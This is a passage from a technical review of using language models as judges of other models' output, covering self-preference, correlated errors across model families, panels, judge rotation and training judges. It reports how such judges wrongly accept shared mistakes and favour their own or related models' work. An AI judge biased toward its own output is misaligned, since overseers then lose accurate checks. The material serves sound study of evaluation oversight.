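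A judge that reads the generator's answer may also be partial to it, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and for how convincing each generator's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own. A judge that accepts half of the comparable wrong answers from other models would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

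Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. In 79% of the cases where the earlier answer was wrong, the new one repeated the mistake or was compatible with it. Favouritism can't explain this, because the models had no earlier answer to favour. Repeats are more likely when a question has only a few possible answers, and larger models may behave differently. These judges may also have preferred their own wording, even without a name attached, but much of what looks like self-preference may come from a model repeating its own mistake.

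### How often models make the same mistake

To find out how far this extends to different models, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Using only those questions avoids treating two good models as similar just because both are usually right. The data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The last three rows of the table come from a regression and show how much the agreement rate rises under each condition.

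| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose among wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Rise if both models have the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Rise if both have the same base architecture | no data | 7.6 points |
| Rise if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

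On HELM, two accurate models from different developers would be expected to share more of their errors than two average models from the same developer. On Hugging Face, a shared developer and architecture matter more than accuracy. The results don't settle which factor matters more in general, but they show that models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

The random baseline makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers, and two models can choose the same one without having anything else in common. The overlap is harder to explain for some pairs, such as Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

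Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option. It is

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option. The chance level, c_exp, is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies, whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, two models that are each right half the time would agree on 33% of questions by chance, and two that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 81%. To reach a κₚ of about 0.4, the weaker pair would need to agree on 60% of questions and the stronger pair on 89%.

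Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity affects judging by comparing nine judges' verdicts on 39 models. The models answered 8,707 hard questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free answers right or wrong without a reference answer. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

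In one example, a large judge marked a smaller relative. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right on 41% of the questions and the Llama model on 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order. A model's free answers can be better or worse than its multiple-choice answers, so it is uncertain exactly how much the judge overstated accuracy. The example also can't show whether the judge favored its relative's style or shared its mistakes.

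Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, an unrelated judge will offer less protection as generators and judges improve.

Some newer evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three strong judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16.1% on average in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks. Some overlap would occur by chance. If the figure is the share of items both judges in a pair got wrong, out of those at least one got wrong, two independent judges that each err on 20% of items would overlap by 11%. So the judges' errors may not have been independent, but each judge made many that the others could have caught.

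### The rate at which two models accept the same false claim

Choosing a judge requires knowing how many mistakes the two models make, as well as how often those mistakes coincide. Two excellent models may share most of their errors but make very few. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that takes both into account.

For each claim in a set of false claims, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of shared false acceptance.

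The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The shared rate is therefore p₁p₂ plus the covariance of E₁ and E₂. The covariance, in turn, equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Putting these together gives

shared false acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂)).

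The p₁p₂ term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the rest is the extra overlap due to correlation. The total can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because the models can't both accept a claim that one of them rejects.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims, ranging from simple facts to the sentiment of film reviews. They took the main verdicts from the models' internal activations, using simple trained classifiers called linear probes. The table compares pairs of models from the same family to pairs from different families, for two ways of fitting the probe.

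| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Shared false acceptance, same family | Shared false acceptance, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Using a judge from a different model family reduced the correlation with both probes, but shared false acceptance fell by less than a point with one probe and rose by half a point with the other.

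Accuracy explains part of this. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the logistic probe gave 8.4% both within and across families, while the mass-mean figures stayed at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. When they compared only models of similar size, they no longer found a statistically significant difference in correlation or shared false acceptance.

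Shared false acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a much wider spread than between the family averages. Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation could lead to more shared false acceptance. On simple factual statements, the least correlated pair had a shared rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the rates were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

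The main limitation of Gorbett and colleagues' study is that the models judged fixed claims, not each other's writing. They note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output. A verdict read from a model's activations may also differ from the verdict it would write after reasoning about a draft. Their figures are therefore more useful for showing how accuracy trades off against correlation than for predicting how well a particular judge will perform.

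### A worked choice

Suppose a generator wrongly accepts 20% of false claims about what requests mean, and assume it would write these misreadings into its specifications. The team can choose a related judge that wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, an unrelated judge with the same error rate, or an unrelated judge with a 20% error rate. The formula gives these results with the mass-mean correlations from Gorbett and colleagues.

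| Judge | Judge's error rate | ρ | Overlap if independent | Extra overlap from correlation | Shared false acceptance | Share of the generator's errors that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 10% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 32% |
| Unrelated, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 26% |
| Unrelated, less accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 41% |

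When the two judges are equally accurate, the unrelated one is better by 1.2 points. It loses this advantage once its error rate reaches about 14%. A team should therefore prefer an unrelated judge when the two are about equally accurate, but it shouldn't accept a much less accurate judge just because it comes from a different developer. The formula covers only false acceptances, not rejections of faithful drafts.

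*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a stronger case against related judges, arguing that a writer and a reviewer from the same family are effectively two samples from one source. When two models are correlated, it argues, the rate at which both miss an error approaches either model's own miss rate. In the example, the shared rate would be 2% if the errors were independent and 10% if they overlapped as much as possible, so the related judge's 6.3% is about halfway between. A related judge therefore still catches many errors, though far fewer than its general error rate would suggest.

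The last column of the table shows how misleading that general error rate can be. The related judge accepts 10% of all false claims but 32% of those that the generator also accepts. If the team tested this judge on random faults, or on faulty drafts from other models, it would expect the judge to miss one error in ten, but in use the judge would miss almost one in three. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that the test items have to be the generator's own errors.

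A better generator can make this problem worse. If the generator accepted only 5% of false claims and the correlation stayed at 0.36, the related judge would accept 57% of those errors. The correlation might well change as the generator improves, but the example shows why a judge that worked well for one generator may be much less useful for a better one.

Without gold labels, a team can still detect some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. A team could do the same with a specification by asking each model, in separate conversations, whether the draft accepts position 3 and whether the draft rejects position 3.

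However, two models that consistently misread the draft in the same way will pass this check. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the cases that a typical pair of models both accepted in their yes-or-no outputs were false. The check could prove an error in only 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted cases.

### Judging what other models wrote

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models judge solutions written by themselves, by other models in their family and by models from other families. The problems came from nine sets of questions in mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

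Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by subtracting the generator's accuracy from the share of accepted solutions that are correct. In Verus-SpecGym, for example, 63.8% of GPT-5.3-Codex's compiled drafts passed the tests, compared with 86.4% of those it accepted as a judge, a gain of 22.6 points. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, larger for solutions from related models, and largest for solutions from other model families.

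The comparison keeps the judge fixed and changes the generator, so it is weaker support for unrelated judges than it seems. A strong model's relatives are often strong too, so they leave less room for improvement and their remaining errors are harder to spot. A team choosing a judge, however, has a fixed generator and varies only the judge. The study also found more false acceptances when the judge's and generator's solutions were more similar in content, even across families. This agrees with Goel and colleagues, but it doesn't show how many more errors an unrelated judge would catch in the same drafts.

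Research on software suggests another limit to what an unrelated judge can do. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions of a program often failed on the same inputs, although engineers have long hoped to make systems safer by having separate teams write several versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding agents. The agents worked from the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Forty-eight programs passed a screening test, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs.

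At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. These shared failures occurred across agents from different developers and across programming languages. Ron and colleagues traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The count may still miss some shared misunderstandings, because two programs can fail on different inputs for the same reason. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models and 224 problems, therefore adds a manual search for common causes.

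If a request is ambiguous, even an unrelated judge may choose the same wrong reading as the generator. Clarifying the request would help more than changing the judge. The judge can also pick up the generator's reading from the material it receives. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a second agent writing tests is less likely to repeat the first agent's misunderstanding only if it doesn't adopt the first agent's interpretation, for instance by reading its code or explanations. The paper leaves open whether this separation is enough or the agents also need to be different models.

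### An unrelated judge with a weak calibration

Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, chose an unrelated judge. Their method turns 20 pairs of preferred and rejected answers into a written specification of how a model should respond, and adds it to the model's instructions. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Kimi K2.6 wrote the specification, and Qwen 2.5 32B followed it. The judge, GLM-5.1, belongs to none of these model families. It compared Qwen's answers under the specification with those of a copy of Qwen that the researchers had trained on about 1,000 preference pairs. With the best specification writer for each of seven datasets, the answers written under the specification won 75% of comparisons on average.

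Before relying on GLM-5.1, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether it could pick the preferred answer in pairs with gold labels. They describe all three results as clearly above chance.

| Dataset | Correct verdicts | 95% confidence interval | Probability of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-DPO (mathematics) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% | 6% |
| Truthy-DPO (common misconceptions) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 39% to 78% | 25% |
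| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 50% to 78% | 4% |

The result on Truthy-DPO is consistent with guessing. Overall, the judge gave 52 correct verdicts out of 80, which shows some ability, but its true accuracy could be as low as 54%.

Krishnan and colleagues also used the same samples to choose the judge. A closed model from another developer was right on 50% of the mathematics pairs, 80% of the Truthy-DPO pairs and 65% of the Stack Exchange pairs. Its total was also 52 out of 80. They rejected it as the main judge because of the mathematics result, but a difference of four pairs out of 20 could easily be due to chance.

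There is a further puzzle in the win rates. Suppose the judge is right with probability a, whichever side wrote the better answer, and the specification truly wins a share t of comparisons. The judge will then report a win rate of

at + (1 − a)(1 − t).

If a judge's accuracy a is above 0.5, the win rate it gives can't exceed a. A judge with 65% accuracy would give a specification a win rate of at most 65%, even if the specification won every time. Yet GLM-5.1 gave win rates of 83% on Stack Exchange, 80% on Truthy-DPO and 75% on Math-DPO. The comparisons may have been easier than the calibration pairs, or the estimate of the judge's accuracy may have been too low because the samples were small. But the judge may also have favored the answers written under the specification for something other than their quality, which an unrelated judge can do as easily as a related one.

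Earlier experiments used a Gemma model as the judge, so the results for specifications written by Gemma 4 31B allow a rough comparison between a related and an unrelated judge. Averaged over the seven datasets, the win rate was 65% with the Gemma judge and 69% with GLM-5.1, which shows no sign that the Gemma judge favoured a related model's specifications. But the two judges disagreed widely on individual datasets. On Truthy-DPO, the win rate was 93% with Gemma and 68% with GLM-5.1. On HH-Helpful, a set of general requests, it was 29% with Gemma and 58% with GLM-5.1, so the specification appeared to lose with one judge and win with the other. Better calibration would have helped more here than ensuring that the judge was unrelated.

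### When relatedness matters less

Qwen wrote the answers on both sides of that comparison, so a general bias towards Qwen's style would have helped both. The same is true whenever a team uses one judge to compare two set-ups of one generator, such as two prompts for writing specifications. If the judge is equally lenient towards both, the effect may largely cancel out.

With s for the share of faithful drafts, and m and f again for the judge's rates of false acceptance and wrongful rejection, the judge reports a pass rate of

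s(1 − f) + (1 − s)m.

For two set-ups with faithful shares s₁ and s₂ and the same m and f, the difference in reported pass rates is

(s₂ − s₁)(1 − f − m).

As long as m and f add up to less than 1, the judge's errors reduce the difference between the better set-up and the worse one but don't reverse it. The table shows this for two prompts and two judges. Both judges wrongly reject 8% of faithful drafts, but the unrelated judge accepts 25% of faulty drafts and the related one accepts 35%.

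| | Prompt A (60% faithful) | Prompt B (70% faithful) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the unrelated judge | 65.2% | 71.9% | 6.7 points |
| Reported by the related judge | 69.2% | 74.9% | 5.7 points |

Both judges give prompt B a higher pass rate, although the related judge needs a somewhat larger sample to show the difference. But all four pass rates are too high, and the related judge's are further off. A team that has to report what share of its specifications are faithful can't rely on these errors cancelling out.

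Cancellation also fails if a new set-up changes the kind of errors the generator makes. Suppose only 55% of prompt C's drafts are faithful, but the rest are wrong because of a misreading that the related judge shares, so the judge accepts half of them. The measured pass rate will be 73.1%, which puts prompt C above prompt A even though prompt A is better. This could happen if another model from the judge's family wrote prompt C and included its own interpretation of the request.

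*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) provides a practical example of cancellation. It compares ways of building systems that look up documents and have a model answer from them. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers for every set-up and also judged whether they were faithful to the documents. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged instead, the scores changed but the ranking of the four main set-ups didn't. On 220 examples, the scores of a third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's. Levy and colleagues therefore treat the scores as approximate and base their main conclusions on the rankings. But four set-ups are few, and the ranking of two set-ups with close scores could easily be less stable.

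Comparisons between different generators are much less safe. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 contests on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rankings by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each matched on 30, and GPT-6 Luna matched on only 21. A random ranking would match on about 18.

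Family preference explains only part of this. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own developers' systems more than the voters did, but Haiku favoured its own developer's systems less. Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. Replacing Luna with an unrelated judge would have fixed the ranking only if the new judge's preferences happened to be close to the voters'. Voters' preferences don't measure correctness, so the stronger Claude models may have been right in some of their disagreements with the voters.

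## Using several judges

A team that doesn't know which judge's preferences to trust can combine the verdicts of several judges, which researchers call a panel or a jury. Suppose five judges score a draft out of 100. All five overrate it by 4 points because they misread the request in the same way, and one of them adds another 6 points because it is related to the generator and favors its work. The panel's average is too high by 4 + 6/5 = 5.2 points, compared with 10 points for that judge alone. Adding more unrelated judges that share the misreading would bring the error closer to 4 points but never below it.

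The same holds when the judges vote to accept or reject. In a panel of five, the related judge's vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly. But if three judges share a misreading, the faulty draft passes even if none of them is biased toward it.

### Nine judges, about two votes

The case for panels rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than wrong and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. If nine independent judges each answered 68% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the majority would be correct on 87% of them. Verga and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which reported that panels of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. Many later evaluations used panels for this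 reason.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether judges' errors are independent. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged items from four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two hypotheses. One hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and the majority label served as the gold label. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers to a request.

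To measure independence, Kohli recorded a 1 for each item a judge got wrong and a 0 for each it got right, and then calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. On MNLI, the average correlation φ was 0.391. If k judges have errors with the same variance v and an average correlation φ, the variance of their average is

(v/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ).

For n independent judges, it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

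n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. With five judges, n is already about 1.95. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding judges with the same correlation would never equal three independent ones.

The effective number of votes measures how much a panel steadies the result, not how accurate the result is. To estimate the loss in accuracy, Kohli simulated judges with the same error patterns at each difficulty level but independent votes.

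| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | Accuracy of the best single judge | Simulated accuracy with independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. Removing a judge often made the panel's majority vote more accurate. On MNLI, six of the nine possible removals did so, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

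Ambiguous items could also make the judges' errors correlate, since nine models may share a defensible interpretation that most people reject. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes, so at least part of the correlation came from shared tendencies. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were contradiction labels on items where people saw no contradiction.

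Choosing judges from different families helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different families and 0.44 for pairs from the same family. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). This fits what Kim and colleagues found about errors that accurate models share. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

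A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Independent judges would almost never have all chosen the same wrong label. Still, the panel was right on 91% of unanimous items but only 63% of the rest, so a split vote is a good reason to send an item to an expert.

### Why the best judge can beat a panel that beats the average

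Kohli argues that these results don't contradict Verga and colleagues, because the earlier study compared panels with the average judge. On MNLI, for example, the nine judges were right on 67.5% of the items on average, while the panel was right on 72.0% and the best judge on 71.8%. Voting lifts the panel above the average judge by removing some mistakes that only a few judges make, but it also lets weaker judges outvote the best one.

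This may not fully reconcile the two studies. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that a diverse panel usually agrees with people more closely than any single judge does. If that description is right, differences in the tasks and judges must explain part of the disagreement.

A team also has to know which judge is best before it can rely on that judge alone. Kohli used gold labels to find that Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best on SNLI. Without labels, a team might choose one of the worst. A panel protects against that mistake but costs several times as much as a single judge. If a team has enough labels to compare its candidates, it may do better to use only the best one.

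None of Kohli's tasks involved specifications, and Kohli notes that the correlation may differ for work such as code review. It could well be lower. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found a 20.6% overlap between strong judges' errors on coding tasks, which implies a correlation of about 0.18 on the same assumptions as before. Three such judges would be worth 2.2 independent votes, as many as Kohli's nine judges. A team can measure the correlation in its own panel as Kohli did, preferably using only faulty drafts. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

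### Majority votes and unanimous votes

In a majority vote, every judge marks every draft and the more common verdict is final, so five equally priced judges cost five times as much as one. Pombal and colleagues measured how much partiality such a vote removes. Their committee, the largest model from each of five families, marked the same programs that the judges had marked individually. As before, the ratio in the table is how often the judge or committee passed a member's failed tests, divided by how often it passed the failed tests of models unrelated to that member.

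| Committee member | Ratio when the member judges alone | Ratio when the committee judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Pombal and colleagues count the falls for the first four members as significant reductions in self-preference. That is fair for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemma's ratio was already 1 when it judged alone, so it had no self-preference to reduce. Under the committee, Gemma's failures were less than half as likely to pass as those of unrelated models, probably because its mistakes were more obvious.

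GPT-5's remaining 4.2 may partly reflect how subtle its mistakes are. Self-preference can't fully explain it, because the committee could pass one of GPT-5's failures only if at least two judges from other families passed it too. The same data also provide direct evidence that judges share errors. On tests that all twelve generators had failed, the only correct verdict was "failed", yet the five judges still tended to pass the same ones. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15, where chance would give zero.

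On IFEval, the committee made no significant difference for any member, including GPT-5, whose ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.1. Pombal and colleagues also say that including accurate judges matters more than including many families. However, the regression behind this claim predicts the members' average bias when they judge alone, not the bias of their combined vote.

A majority vote treats false acceptances and wrongful rejections alike, which is not ideal for specifications. Accepting a draft only if every judge accepts it reduces false acceptances but increases wrongful rejections. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues used such a rule with two judges for their Lean translations. Suppose two judges each accept 25% of faulty drafts and reject 8% of faithful ones, with a correlation of 0.35 between the judges for each kind of error.

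| | False acceptances | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25.0% | 8.0% |
| Both must accept, errors correlated | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Both must accept, errors independent | 6.3% | 15.4% |

The second judge halves the false acceptances, but it would have cut them by three quarters if the judges' errors were independent. For a team that mainly fears false acceptances, using a second judge this way is probably better than adding two more for a majority vote.

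### Leaving out related and unreliable judges

A team can also remove biased judges before scoring. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that ranks models for a custom task without human labels. The models write the questions, answer them and score one another's answers. When the system scores a model, it can drop every judge from that model's developer and average the remaining judges' scores. This reduces the number of judge calls, but the team needs access to good models from several developers.

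When Apartsin and Aperstein dropped the related judges, none of the rankings they checked changed, and no model's score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as a sign that the mixed panel was already fair, but the test had little chance of detecting an unfair one. On the questions with an answer key, the three main judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) gave identical verdicts on every item, so removing one could hardly change the result. On the medical questions, the two candidates that were only 0.009 apart were both OpenAI models, so both lost the same judge.

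The procedure can also introduce bias. If GPT-4o is generally lenient, dropping it only for OpenAI's models lowers their scores relative to other companies' models. To compare generators fairly, a team should use the same judges for all of them, and no judge should be related to any of the generators. This isn't always possible. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but one of the reviewing systems it covers is built from models of all three companies, so every judge is related to that system. The paper also notes that comparing the three judges can't reveal a preference they all share, such as one for a certain style of prose.

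Apartsin and Aperstein found that unreliable judges can do more harm than related ones. As they added judges in order of how well they agreed with the others, the reliability of the average score fell from 0.70 with two judges to 0.45 with three and 0.40 with four. This measure rises with agreement, so it would also rise if judges made the same mistakes. But unreliable judges also did harm in a test on summaries and code that used reference answers. Adding three deliberately broken judges to a panel of four cut the correlation between the panel's scores and the reference measure from 0.238 to 0.126.

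The proposed remedy weights each judge by how closely it agrees with the rest of the panel. The broken judges got almost no weight, and the correlation recovered to 0.228. The method needs no labels or extra judge calls. With the four original judges, it raised the correlation only from 0.238 to 0.246, while the best single judge reached 0.31.

Weighting judges by agreement fails when the majority shares an error. When Apartsin and Aperstein put five judges with the same systematic fault on a panel with four competent ones, the five received all the weight and the ranking of the models reversed. They think judges from different developers are unlikely to share a fault, but Kohli's correlations suggest that using different developers gives only weak protection. If most models tend to misread a request in the same way, the one judge that reads it correctly would appear to be faulty.

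### Rotating the judges

*CyclicJudge* describes a method that gets much of a panel's benefit with only one judge marking each item. The items are shuffled and the judges assigned in turn, so with 80 items and five judges, each judge marks 16. If one judge is usually a point too generous and another a point too harsh, the differences cancel in the average because each marks the same number of items. Without shuffling, a list sorted by topic might give some judges more of the hard items than others.

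Zhu and colleagues compare rotation with two other ways of spending the same budget. Let n be the number of items, B the number of judge calls per item and K the number of judges. Let g be the variance between repeated answers to the same item, j the variance between the judges' average scores for the model, and e the remaining noise. Apart from differences between the items themselves, which are the same for all three, the variance of the final score is

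- (Kg + e) / nB if all K judges mark each answer;
- (g + j + e) / nB if a randomly chosen judge marks each answer; and
- (g + e) / nB if the judges rotate.

Rotating the judges avoids the j term and, unlike using the full panel, allows each call to mark a new answer. A single fixed judge does worst because its offset stays the same however many items it marks.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and also serve as the judges. They then repeatedly drew five judge calls per question from the full set of scores and checked whether these ranked the same model first as the full panel did.

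| Use of five judge calls per question | How often the top model differed from the full panel's |
|---|---|
| One judge marks everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges mark one answer | 27% |
| Rotation | 20% |

On MindEval, a test of conversations about mental health, a single judge chose a different top model 20% of the time, and the other three methods never did.

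These figures show only how well rotation reproduces the panel's ranking, which could itself be wrong. The panel's averages still include any bias the judges share and a fifth of each judge's bias towards its own answers. Qwen, for example, gave its own answers 8.02 out of 10, ranking itself joint first, while the other four judges gave them 6.91 on average. The panel's average for Qwen is therefore 7.13, which is the score rotation is meant to reproduce. A team could avoid this self-preference by rotating among judges unrelated to the generators.

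Rotating judges suits a team that wants to estimate the average quality of a generator's specifications. It helps much less when the team has to decide whether to accept a particular draft, because only one judge reads each draft.

### Training judges towards the group's answers

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of models to train the judges, not to vote on the drafts. Each model writes several responses to a training prompt, and a separate program measures how close each response is in meaning to the other models' responses. The closest (most typical) and least close responses form a pair, and further training teaches every model to prefer the typical one. Afterwards, each judge works alone, with one call per verdict.

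For Qwen2.5-7B, the procedure took 13.3 hours of GPU time, compared with 1.3 hours for using the model unchanged. Its average accuracy over five sets of comparisons rose by about three points, to 66.7%. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 51% of the time, down from 66%. But the model wrote its "own" answers before training, so part of the fall may only reflect a change in how it writes.

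The gains were uneven. Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate on two of the five sets, falling from 71.1% to 66.2% on one of them. When Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen models together, the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest, chose its own wrong answers more often on one set of trivia questions (31%, up from 21%). They tested only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger models a team would normally choose as judges.

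The training target is a bigger concern for checking specifications. A response scores well if it resembles what the group writes, whether or not it is correct, so if most of the models share a misreading, the training will push the others towards it.

### When judges read one another's reviews

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges correct one another through discussion, as members of a human committee can. It used 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Up to eight models from different families reviewed each paper, and the study followed the process through the authors' replies, a discussion and a final decision.

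A single model agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. The eight reviews combined still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Discussion didn't correct these errors. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with the human ratings. Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

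In a separate experiment, nine models each made the final decision from a set of reviews. According to Newsroom America, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by models, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences based their decisions on them. The standard throughout is agreement with human reviewers, who can also be wrong. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only the models noticed.

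A team that uses a panel of judges on specifications should collect every verdict before any judge sees another's. If the team then wants the judges to share their findings, they can exchange test cases instead of opinions, since a test's result doesn't depend on how many judges thought of it.

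## Setting up the judging so that authorship matters less

Outvoting a biased judge limits the damage but doesn't change the judge's preference. To remove it, a team needs some idea of the cause. The judge may recognise its own text, or it may favour any text that seems familiar. The generator may also have learned from text written by the judge or a related model. Each explanation suggests a different safeguard, and some of the obvious safeguards don't work.

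### Recognising one's own text

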